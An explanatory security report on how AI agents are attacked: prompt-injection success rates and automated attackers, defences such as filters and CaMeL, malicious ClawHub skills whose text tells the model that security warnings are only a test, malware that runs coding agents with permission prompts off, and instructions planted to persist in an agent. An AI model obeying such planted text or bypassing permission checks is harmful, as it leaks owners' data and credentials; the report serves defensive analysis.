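The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one strong attack got through 4.7% of the time, much higher than the 0.5% in the contest, where weak attempts also counted. The formula, which treats attempts as independent, predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. They are lower largely because some set-ups fail almost at once, while others withstand everything the attacker tries.

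An average success rate can therefore be misleading about any one target. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, but all the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in thirteen worked.

Anthropic reported both measures for its two latest Opus models at the time, with extended reasoning on. The added safeguards were a filter on incoming text in all three tests, plus a check on the agent's actions in the browser test.

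| Test | Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 | 5.11% | 8 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 | 0.25% | 1 |
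| Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Attackers can also learn from their failures, and AI models can now do this for them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of contest scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined whether the low attack success rates on recent models meant that the problem was nearly solved. The researchers had 16 AI agents work in pairs, share notes on what had worked and try up to 320 times in each of 100 invented scenarios. The agents tried to make the target carry out an action unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor.

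The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted attack in 87 of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one. The attacks had harmless goals, which probably made them easier because the target was less likely to flag them as suspicious, and the Gemini models ran without their outside filters. Argon was also the strongest attacker. When weaker Gemini models attacked it, Argon resisted almost everything in the first 150 attempts. A defence that works this year may therefore fail next year against stronger attackers.

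### Defences and their costs

Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, successful attempts without added safeguards fell by about 90% in all three of Anthropic's tests. But resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee resistance in another. Attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 29.7% of the time in the browser. Training may also make a model refuse legitimate instructions in the documents it reads, which these attack rates don't measure.

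Filters check text before it reaches the model, or actions before the agent carries them out. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter on incoming text cut the number of scenarios in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded from 13 to 4. In the browser test, adding a check on actions brought the number to zero. The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even with no failures in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar ones could still be about 2%, and attackers had only ten attempts at each scenario in the test.

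Willison distrusts filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording until something gets through. A 2025 study described by Kurakin and colleagues is good evidence for his view. In it, Milad Nasr and others attacked twelve published defences. Earlier tests, which used fixed lists of attacks, had put success rates near zero. When Nasr's team used an AI model to revise the attacks in response to each defence, success rates rose above 90%. Palo Alto Networks warns that attackers can also exploit an agent's memory, by splitting an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that the agent stores separately and later combines.

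Filtering also removes useful material. After EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping certain links and images from incoming mail, which has little effect on users. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also reportedly gave customers a way to keep outside messages out of some Copilot searches. This protects them better, but Copilot can then miss an outside email that would have answered the user's question.

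Asking the user before each risky action works only if the user reads the request and can tell that something is wrong. Most OpenClaw users reportedly turn such confirmations off. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users usually look only at an agent's final answer, and that the full record of its actions is too long to check. Anthropic's "auto mode", which combines the two filters from the browser test, has software do much of this checking. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that auto mode is now the default in Claude Code for several subscription types. Users are interrupted less often, but they depend on the filters to catch risky actions they would otherwise have been asked to approve.

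A stricter approach limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and others, one model plans the work from the owner's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and returns only the item the plan calls for, such as the total on an invoice. Ordinary program code tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email. Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information can flow, and PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* that FIDES is meant to prevent injection with certainty rather than make it less likely.

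Clever wording can't make ordinary code break a rule, so these designs are more promising than another filter. They still can't verify that the invoice total is correct, and they make agents less flexible. An agent with a fixed plan can fetch an invoice but can't easily handle "deal with whatever is in my inbox", which is the kind of job people want an assistant for. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where. Willison welcomed CaMeL but says that such designs are for developers and can't help users who put together their own tools. He advises those users to avoid combining the three conditions at all.

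### How useful the route is to a state actor

A state group can attempt a prompt injection just by sending an email. The email needs no malicious program that a virus scanner could find, and the agent acts with permissions its owner gave it, so the company's logs may show only an assistant opening files it opens every day. Anthropic points out that text planted on a public web page can affect every agent that reads it. A group interested in a particular ministry could choose a page that the ministry's officials are likely to consult.

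But the method is unreliable. Attackers seldom know which model, tools and safeguards the victim uses, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Each failed email can also stay in a mailbox as evidence. The more skilled visitors to the OpenClaw decoy ignored the model and attacked the gateway, which makes sense while there are easier ways in.

State groups have the time and money to reduce this uncertainty by practising. A group could buy its own Copilot subscription, or set up OpenClaw with a model it can download, and test attacks out of the victim's sight. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A group that has practised on a close copy of its target could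 therefore succeed much more often than the average rates suggest, while one that attacks an unfamiliar set-up would probably succeed less often.

Intruders can practise most easily on a standard product like Copilot, because it works in much the same way for many customers. But Microsoft can fix Copilot for all of them at once, as it did with the EchoLeak flaw. OpenClaw set-ups vary more, so an attack that works on one may fail on another, but each owner has to install the fixes.

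A successful injection may produce only one leak or one action. To read a ministry's correspondence for years, a group would have to succeed repeatedly or plant an instruction in the agent's memory. OpenClaw keeps much of that memory in plain text files, so the owner could find the instruction by reading them.

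## Can an intruder reach agents through their add-ons and code packages?

An intruder who tries to hijack an agent with a planted email has to get past the model's training and any filters. The intruder can avoid much of this difficulty by using an add-on, because the owner chooses to install it and wants the agent to follow it. Since August 2025, attackers have repeatedly reached agents through add-ons or the code packages that agents and their tools rely on. Criminals seem to be behind most of these attacks, but state groups were tampering with software updates and packages well before agents became common.

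### What an agent is built from

Suppose the owner of the small firm installs a skill for reading invoices. The skill has her agent run a short script, which uses an open-source package to extract text from PDF files. That package uses several others. She also adds a connector to her accounting service, and the connector brings in packages of its own. Programmers publish such packages in public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript.

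These parts make up the agent's supply chain. The owner has probably never heard of most of the people who maintain them, but any of these maintainers can publish a new version that her computer may install automatically. An intruder who takes over one maintainer's account can reach many users at once without knowing who they are.

Checking an add-on or code package before installing it doesn't protect against later changes. The publisher of postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector for an email service, released a series of harmless versions, then one in September 2025 that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. OpenClaw offers limited protection against altered add-ons. Deng and colleagues found that it loads plugins without strictly checking their integrity and lets owners turn off the check on a plugin's digital signature.

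### Why a skill differs from an ordinary app

A browser extension does harm through its code, which the browser restricts, but a skill can do harm through written instructions alone. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied 31,132 skills and found that 88.5% had no scripts. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), Yang, Ying and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets. It contains no program for a virus scanner to examine, but its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

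The agent carries out these instructions with its own permissions, which in OpenClaw are typically the same as the owner's. Liu and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration by the security firm Cato Networks, in which a skill for making GIF images downloaded and ran ransomware. The user approved the skill once and saw no further permission requests.

The damage a skill can do also depends on the agent. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that the same text can have different effects on different machines, because the agent's settings determine which tools it can use. A malicious skill would find little to exploit in an agent confined to a sandbox with no passwords.

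Some harmful skills contain nothing that resembles malware. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found one on ClawHub that offered advice on banks and brokers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to always use its links, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the skill. A state group could use the same design to send different instructions after installation, though Unit 42 linked this skill only to money-making.

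### How many skills are weak, and how many are malicious?

A skill with a weakness could help an attacker, perhaps because its author was careless, while a malicious skill was written to harm the user. Headlines about skills often confuse the two. The security firm Snyk (2026), for example, scanned 3,984 skills in early February 2026 and found at least one security issue in 1,467 of them (36.82%). Its headline called these "malicious payloads", but they include skills with passwords left in their text and skills that only read outside web pages. Snyk's researchers confirmed malicious content in 76 skills, and *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026), the research write-up by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, gives only that figure for malicious payloads.

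Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" just as broadly. In December 2025, they collected skills from two marketplaces other than ClawHub, searched them for 14 risky patterns and had a language model review the matches. The method flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the researchers put the true share between 23% and 30%. They say the method can't distinguish malice from negligence or from code that is merely risky. For instance, it flagged two-thirds of the skills for security testing, many of which need to do dangerous things. About 5.2% of all skills contained patterns the researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent, but they didn't confirm that intent case by case.

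The security firm Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, looking only for malicious ones. It found 341, and a researcher checked each of those. A separate audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills likely to be malicious. The largest data set is in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA. It records ClawHub's own automated verdicts on 67,453 skills at the end of May.

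| Audit | Skills examined | Weak or suspicious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132, two other marketplaces | 26.1% | Not counted separately |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857, ClawHub | Not counted | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984, ClawHub and another marketplace | 36.8% | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556, OpenClaw skills | Not counted | 49 (1.9%), "likely" |
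| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453, ClawHub | 37.8% | 206 (0.3%), automated verdict |

Koi's and Snyk's figures for the share of malicious skills differ sixfold, although they counted within days of each other. Koi had sent ClawHub its list for removal, and ClawHub may have removed many of those skills before Snyk's scan. Snyk also confirmed cases by hand from a sample of a few hundred, so it may have missed others.

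Even experts can disagree about whether a skill is malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study of 98,380 had classed as malicious. They confirmed 95 and judged the others to be harmless, risky without ill intent, or too ambiguous to classify.

Intruders can also exploit skills that are insecure but not malicious. In *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), Snyk reported that 283 ClawHub skills, about 7%, handled credentials insecurely. Another 17.7% fetched content from outside sources, where someone could plant instructions. But an intruder has to find and exploit these weaknesses, while someone who publishes a malicious skill only has to wait for people to install it.

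### The campaign on ClawHub

Of the 341 malicious skills that Koi found, 335 came from what looked like a single campaign, which the firm named ClawHavoc. According to Snyk, publishing a skill on ClawHub at the time required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

The attackers disguised the skills as popular tools. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube and 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own installation program. The documentation looked professional, but in a "Prerequisites" section the attackers said that the skill needed another program to work. They told Windows users to download a password-protected archive, which many virus scanners can't open. They told Mac users to copy a command from a web page and run it, which downloaded a program from the attackers' server.

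On Macs, that program was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that programmers use to log in to other computers. The Windows version could also record what the victim typed.

The trick is older than agents, but a careful person might refuse to run an unknown command. Agents make the trick more effective because they may treat the "prerequisite" as an ordinary step in the job and run the command themselves. Snyk found that 91% of the skills it confirmed as malicious also contained text meant to manipulate the model, such as a claim that security warnings were only part of a test.

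The six skills outside the campaign were closer to what a spy would want. Two offered working searches of a betting market, but a line hidden in their code gave the attacker direct control of the machine whenever someone used the search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the file containing the agent's keys to an outside address. With those keys, an intruder could use the agent's connected services without returning to the victim's computer.

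Removing the skills did not end the campaign. ClawHub took down one fake installation tool on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a near-copy was still available and had almost 100 installations. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which then had over 10,700 skills in total. These figures do not show how many people lost passwords.

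### Has scanning made the marketplace safer?

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus programs, and with its own system, ClawScan. It blocks downloads of skills that it judges malicious. In June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector program looks for risky instructions as well as risky code.

The share of ClawHub skills identified as malicious fell from 11.9% in Koi's first audit to 0.3% in the data from the end of May, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. Researchers checked Koi's cases, while a language model produced nearly all the later verdicts. Any malicious skill that the scanners missed would count as clean, and Koc and colleagues say their data do not estimate how common malicious skills are. Some of the drop is probably real, since ClawHub removed hundreds of near-identical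 skills that were easy to recognise.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two of them, published on 17 May, used the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign, and one of these had passed ClawHub's automated audit. The publisher of a third skill had added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after the malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. The security firm JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, but anyone could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

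ClawHub's scanners also disagree with one another. Xiong and Zhang compared the verdicts of a language-model scanner, a rule-based scanner and VirusTotal on 61,990 skills in June. At least one of them flagged 24,148 skills, but all three agreed on only 446. Koc and colleagues attribute such disagreement partly to the scanners looking for different things. Among the 206 skills with a malicious verdict in their data, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector did much more of the flagging among the 25,504 "suspicious" skills, where the concern was usually excessive power rather than malware.

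To check the scanners' verdicts, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, VirusTotal 25% and the rule-based scanner 22%. The reviewers would still have flagged about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. Those skills aren't necessarily malicious, because the reviewers also flagged risks to privacy or money. The sample also came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archived copy.

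Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based engine blocked no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. That figure probably understates ClawHub's protection, since the marketplace also runs other scanners and most of the malicious test skills were artificial. The most accurate scanner that any marketplace uses missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and blocked 17.8% of the harmless ones. Two large marketplaces ran no scanner at all.

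False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner with those error rates would flag 95 of them, along with about 1,760 of the 9,900 harmless skills. Only about one in twenty flagged skills would be malicious. Someone would have to review the rest, or users would learn to ignore the warnings. One harmless skill in the test triggered an alarm for sending a key back to the telephone service that issued it, which is a normal way to log in.

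Better scanners are available. Skill-vetter, which is openly published but not used by any marketplace, missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. With the cheapest model tested, it cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, so scanning ClawHub's roughly 65,000 skills would cost less than $100. The human judgement that follows is the expensive part. Users provide little of that judgement in public, and 78% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment in June.

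ClawHub had only proposed digital signing when Koc and colleagues wrote their paper, so signing can't yet account for any improvement. A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. This would make it harder to pass off a fake as ClawHub's official tool. It would not have stopped the publisher of postmark-mcp, who would have signed the harmful version himself. A signature also doesn't help when a skill fetches new instructions from a website each time it runs. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of confirmed malicious ones relied on such outside content.

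### Attacks through the packages underneath

An owner who never installs a skill still depends on open-source packages. In August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated build process of Nx, a popular tool for JavaScript programmers, and stole a credential for publishing it. They released malicious versions on npm. When a programmer installed one, it searched the machine for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and publicly posted what it found under the victim's GitHub account.

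The malware also checked whether the victim had a coding agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it started the agent with its permission prompts turned off and asked it to look for files likely to contain secrets. In some cases the model refused. The attackers' program already had the victim's permissions, so the agent gave them no new access, but it saved them from having to predict where each victim kept valuable files. The search could also look to security software like a programmer using a familiar tool.

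The attackers left the stolen secrets where anyone could read them, until GitHub took the collections down. A state group could have copied them without taking part in the attack, and investigators would have struggled to detect the copying.

In March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a Python package included in many agent tools. LiteLLM lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, and a server that runs it often holds keys to several AI services as well as cloud accounts. TeamPCP had earlier compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build process, and this apparently gave it the credentials to publish LiteLLM. It uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI that collected passwords and keys. One of them ran whenever any Python program started, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM.

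One of the first people to notice the attack got LiteLLM without choosing to, because a connector in his code editor depended on it. An inventory of a company's agents would miss such a case unless it also listed the packages each connector installs.

TeamPCP's wider campaign also included package descriptions written to mislead AI assistants. A programmer may ask an assistant to choose a package or check whether one is safe, and the assistant will usually read the description. The description can work as a prompt injection before anyone runs the package's code.

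PyPI and npm removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Nx within hours, so a company that waits a few days before installing any new version would have avoided both. But the same delay would have left a Langflow server open to the attacks that began about 20 hours after Langflow's developers announced a flaw. Companies can install urgent security fixes at once and delay routine updates, if they can distinguish between them.

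### Criminals, states and cases nobody has solved

State groups have used software supply chains for years, usually to reach particular victims. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the intruders chose only a small share of them to break into further, including nine US federal agencies.

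North Korean groups often target programmers, and their attacks are the closest precedent for attacks on agent users. In a long-running campaign that researchers call Contagious Interview, operators pose as recruiters and ask job applicants to complete a coding test. The test installs a malicious package, often from npm, that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. Security firms have linked hundreds of packages to this campaign. In 2023, a North Korean group also tampered with phone software made by 3CX, after a 3CX employee installed a trading program that the same hackers had altered.

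In March 2026, about a week after the LiteLLM attack, someone took over a maintainer's account for Axios, a very widely used JavaScript package for sending web requests, and published versions that installed a remote-control program. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Axios isn't agent software, but a coding agent that installs or updates packages could have installed a malicious version without its owner typing a command.

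| Case | Way in | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious Interview, ongoing | Fake job tests and malicious packages | North Korean state group |
| Nx, August 2025 | Stolen publishing credential | Unattributed |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Update to a connector | Its publisher, with no known link to a state |
| ClawHavoc, from early 2026 | Malicious skills | Unattributed, probably criminal |
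| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | TeamPCP, criminal |
| Axios, March 2026 | Stolen maintainer's account | North Korean group, according to Google |

The case for calling ClawHavoc criminal is that it used rented malware and targeted cryptocurrency wallets. North Korean groups also steal cryptocurrency, so the choice of targets doesn't rule them out, but it isn't evidence that they were involved either. Neither Koi nor Snyk named a state actor.

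A group that wants money can profit from almost any programmer or cryptocurrency owner who installs a malicious skill, but a spy interested in one ministry has more use for a package or connector that the ministry's staff or suppliers already run. Public marketplaces suit such a spy poorly, because mass campaigns attract researchers and the malicious files remain available for study. Even so, an attack that lasts only a few hours can collect passwords that keep working for months.

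A patient group could also earn a maintainer's trust instead of stealing an account. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, for more than two years and added a backdoor in early 2024. A Microsoft engineer found it by chance while investigating why logins had become slightly slower. Many researchers suspect a state was behind it because it took so much patience, but no government has publicly blamed one. Many of the connectors and packages that agents use depend on one or two volunteers, as XZ Utils did.

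## What does an intruder gain by controlling an agent?

An intruder who takes over an agent, whether through a software flaw, planted text or a malicious add-on, can do roughly what the agent could already do. An agent usually acts with its owner's rights on the machine where it runs. It also stores keys to other services, such as email, so that it can use them when its owner is away. The intruder can use the agent's rights on the machine only while controlling the agent, but can copy the keys and use them from anywhere.

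Most of these keys are tokens. When an owner connects an agent to Slack or Google, the service asks the owner to approve the connection and then issues a token that lets the agent in without the owner's password. Many services do this through a standard called OAuth. These services generally accept a valid token from anyone who presents it.

### Where the keys are

OpenClaw keeps its keys in a hidden folder in the owner's home directory. Its documentation, in *Secrets, storage, and logs*, advises owners to assume that anything in this folder may contain secrets. A subfolder named "credentials" holds logins for chat services such as WhatsApp. The main configuration file can also contain tokens, and databases in the folder hold the keys to AI models and connectors. The folder also contains transcripts of past sessions, which can include private messages, file contents and any passwords the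 owner pasted into the chat.

OpenClaw stored tokens and keys in unencrypted files, which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated a critical threat. OpenClaw now lets owners keep many keys out of plain text, but they have to opt in for each key, and the agent can still read any plain-text copies they leave behind.

The workflow builder n8n encrypts its stored credentials. But a server that runs jobs overnight has to decrypt them without anyone typing a password, so it must have access to the encryption key. According to n8n's *Set a custom encryption key*, the program creates a random key the first time it starts and saves the key in a folder on the server. The security firm GitGuardian points out that the default database of encrypted credentials is in the same folder. An intruder who copies both files can use their own computer to decrypt every credential. GitGuardian counted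 48 flaws that researchers had catalogued in n8n since January 2026, several of which gave access to the server's files or let intruders run code on it.

Even on a fully patched server, an intruder with an n8n access token may be able to use the stored credentials without decrypting them, by setting up a new workflow. GitGuardian searched public code on GitHub for n8n tokens that users had published by mistake, and found 4,576 of them for 1,255 servers. Of the 896 servers it could reach, 321 accepted at least one token. Each token carries only its user's permissions, but many seemed to belong to owners or administrators.

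A shared server collects keys that would otherwise be spread over many laptops. The security firm Cyera, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*, imagined a company with more than 10,000 employees and one shared n8n server. It said that breaking into that server would give attackers "the keys to everything". That would be true only if staff had connected everything to the server, with broad permissions.

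### From an open control panel to full control

In February 2026, MITRE investigated four attacks on OpenClaw, all demonstrations by researchers. In one, Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of open control panels. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case record, *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, describes what he did after finding them.

The panels displayed the agents' configuration files, which contained keys to Anthropic, Telegram and Slack in plain text. O'Reilly also found links for pairing a new device with a Signal account. When he typed requests into one panel's chat window, the agent treated him as its owner and showed him the file containing its standing instructions. By having it use its skills, he eventually gained root access (full administrative control) inside the container where it ran. A container is a partly isolated area of a computer,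 so he did not necessarily control the whole machine.

The container would not have protected the other services, because the keys work from outside it. O'Reilly could have used them to copy entire conversation histories from the connected chat apps and to send messages in the owner's name. A spy could use the same access to approach the owner's colleagues from an account they already trust.

### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

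OpenClaw began as one programmer's project, and a company's own agent might be better protected. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two authorised break-in attempts their IBM Research team made on unnamed commercial products in 2025.

One product used an agent to help programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub. Anyone allowed to file a bug report could hide instructions in it that the agent would read but people viewing the page wouldn't see. When the project's owner asked the agent to look at the report, it ran the hidden commands on the provider's cloud servers. From there, the testers could reach stored copies of other projects' code. The provider had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of those could start other programs.

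The other product let users build their own chatbots and give them tools. Users could run code on the provider's servers with little to contain it. The testers found security certificates and the addresses of internal services there. They also found data left over from earlier sessions, which might have let one user read another's files.

The provider of the bug-fixing agent had relied on its existing monitoring to catch intruders, but the monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted service inside the network. Eykholt and colleagues call such agents "controllable insiders".

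Two products can't show how common these weaknesses are. The team also tested the bug-fixing agent in a separate copy of the live system and had its source code, although they believe a determined attacker could have managed without the code. They stress that many flaws in agents are old ones, such as weak isolation, while MITRE writes of "entirely new" paths for attackers. The bug-fixing agent fits both descriptions because its container had a familiar isolation flaw, but the intruder got commands into it through a new path, by writing a bug report.

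### One chat agent, hundreds of companies

Criminals or spies have already used one company's agent to reach many others. Drift, an AI chat agent made by the American company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites and passes likely customers to the sales staff. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests, so Drift held a token for each company.

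ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* reports that the intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens, so they did not have to deceive the chat agent. Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that they used the tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August.

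Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the intruders also stole tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google confirmed that the intruders had read email in a "very small number" of accounts that customers had linked to Drift.

After exporting the data, the intruders searched it for passwords and for keys to cloud services. Larsen and colleagues think this was the main purpose of the theft. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce, but tokens for other services were still a danger. Google cancelled the email tokens, and on 28 August it advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen. Cancelling tokens did not affect any keys the intruders had found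 in the data. Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni told IT Brew (*Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*, 2026) that such keys stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, which the news site BleepingComputer traced to data from the Drift thefts.

Nobody has publicly established who the intruders were. Google calls them UNC6395, its label for a group it has not yet categorised. A Telegram channel that used the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters, among others, claimed responsibility, but Google's Austin Larsen told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence for a link to ShinyHunters or any other known group. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), published by the security firm Darktrace, still uses only Google's label. The extortion of Grubhub suggests that someone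 wanted money, but the extortionists may have obtained the data from whoever stole it.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an agent's set-up matters. An engineer at a small firm has an assistant linked to her mail, file storage, code, work chat and command line, and an intruder gains full use of the assistant.

| Link | Items the intruder can read | Items the intruder can change | Where the intruder can send things |
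|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 20,000 messages | 20,000, by deleting or moving them | Anyone, in her name |
| File storage | 6,000 files | 4,000 | Anyone, through sharing links |
| Code | 2,000 files | 500 | Everyone who uses the firm's program |
| Work chat | 12,000 messages | 1,000, her own | 150 colleagues, in her name |
| Command line | 10,000 files on her laptop | 10,000 | Any internet address |
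| **Total** | **50,000** | **35,500** | **Five routes** |

Suppose the same assistant can only read mail. It runs on a separate machine that contains no other files and can connect only to the mail service and the AI model. The intruder can read 20,000 items, change none and send nothing out directly.

The restrictions remove every item the intruder could change but only 60% of what they could read. That would hinder a saboteur more than a spy, who may mainly want the mail. The isolated machine makes it hard for the spy to get the messages out, but it is still possible because the assistant shows its answers to the engineer, and EchoLeak sent data out through an image in such an answer.

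The isolation also doesn't help if the mail token leaks some other way, such as from a backup. The spy could then read all 20,000 messages from anywhere, along with any password-reset links that other services send to that address. The engineer could limit this loss by giving the assistant its own mailbox and forwarding only what it needs. If that mailbox held 400 invoices, the spy could read 2% as many messages. OpenClaw similarly recommends a dedicated machine and dedicated accounts for agents that colleagues share, and governments advise organisations to limit what agents may do.

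### What a spy would value

A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years needs access that lasts after someone becomes suspicious. Organisations often respond to a suspected break-in by changing passwords, but some services keep existing tokens valid after a password change. GitGuardian found that in n8n, anyone with the encryption key could fake a login for staff who sign in through their company's central login service, and changing the password for that service would not keep the intruder out. n8n said it planned to address the reported problems, but GitGuardian had not confirmed all the fixes when it published.

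Planted instructions can last too. In another case MITRE investigated, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer used a web page to trick OpenClaw into running a script. The script added lasting instructions to the text the model receives, and the researchers could then send the agent new commands from a remote server. Changing a password wouldn't remove the instructions. Eykholt and colleagues add that an OpenClaw agent can usually change its own settings and code, so planted text could in theory make it switch off its protections.

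Tokens can also stop working suddenly. In one day, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce for every customer. A state group that relied only on such tokens could lose access to hundreds of victims at once.

A spy also benefits if the activity looks normal. Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack wrote in a June 2025 column, quoted by Krebs on Security, that attackers with valid access use "the resources already available to them as authorized users". *OpenClaw and the Growing Security Risks of Agentic AI* (Underhill, 2026) makes the same point about hijacked agents.

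How well an intruder blends in depends on whether they work through the agent or use its keys from another machine. The Drift intruders used the stolen tokens from other machines. They deleted some traces of their searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, and Google could publish the intruders' network addresses and the names of their programs for customers to look for. An intruder who works through the victim's agent doesn't connect from an unfamiliar address, but OpenClaw keeps transcripts that might reveal them. Eykholt and colleagues found that commercial agents did not always record their reasoning and actions.

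The security team may not know that the agent exists. Underhill notes that employees may install OpenClaw on work computers informally. Cyera's *What Ni8mare Teaches Security Leaders About ShadowAI and Modern Risk* suggests that many organisations run n8n servers open to the internet without realising it, but Cyera bases this on an internet scan, which can't show what the servers' owners know. Neither source measures how common unknown agents are. A team that doesn't know about an agent is unlikely to cancel the agent's tokens after a break-in. It might still find the agent through the business services the agent connects to, since many of them show administrators which outside programs their staff have connected.

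### When an ordinary break-in gives as much

An intruder who compromises a laptop can often gain just as much without an agent. Someone who controls the owner's login can read her files, copy the passwords saved in her browser and use any service she is logged in to. Atomic Stealer, the malware in the ClawHub campaign, collected most of this by itself. OpenClaw's documentation treats access to the disk as the boundary of trust, so the program is not designed to protect its transcripts from an intruder who can already read the owner's files.

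An administrator's account can be far more useful to an intruder than an agent, because it may let them reset other people's passwords or read every mailbox in the company. The Drift thefts also did not depend on AI, since an ordinary sales program with the same tokens would have exposed the same Salesforce records.

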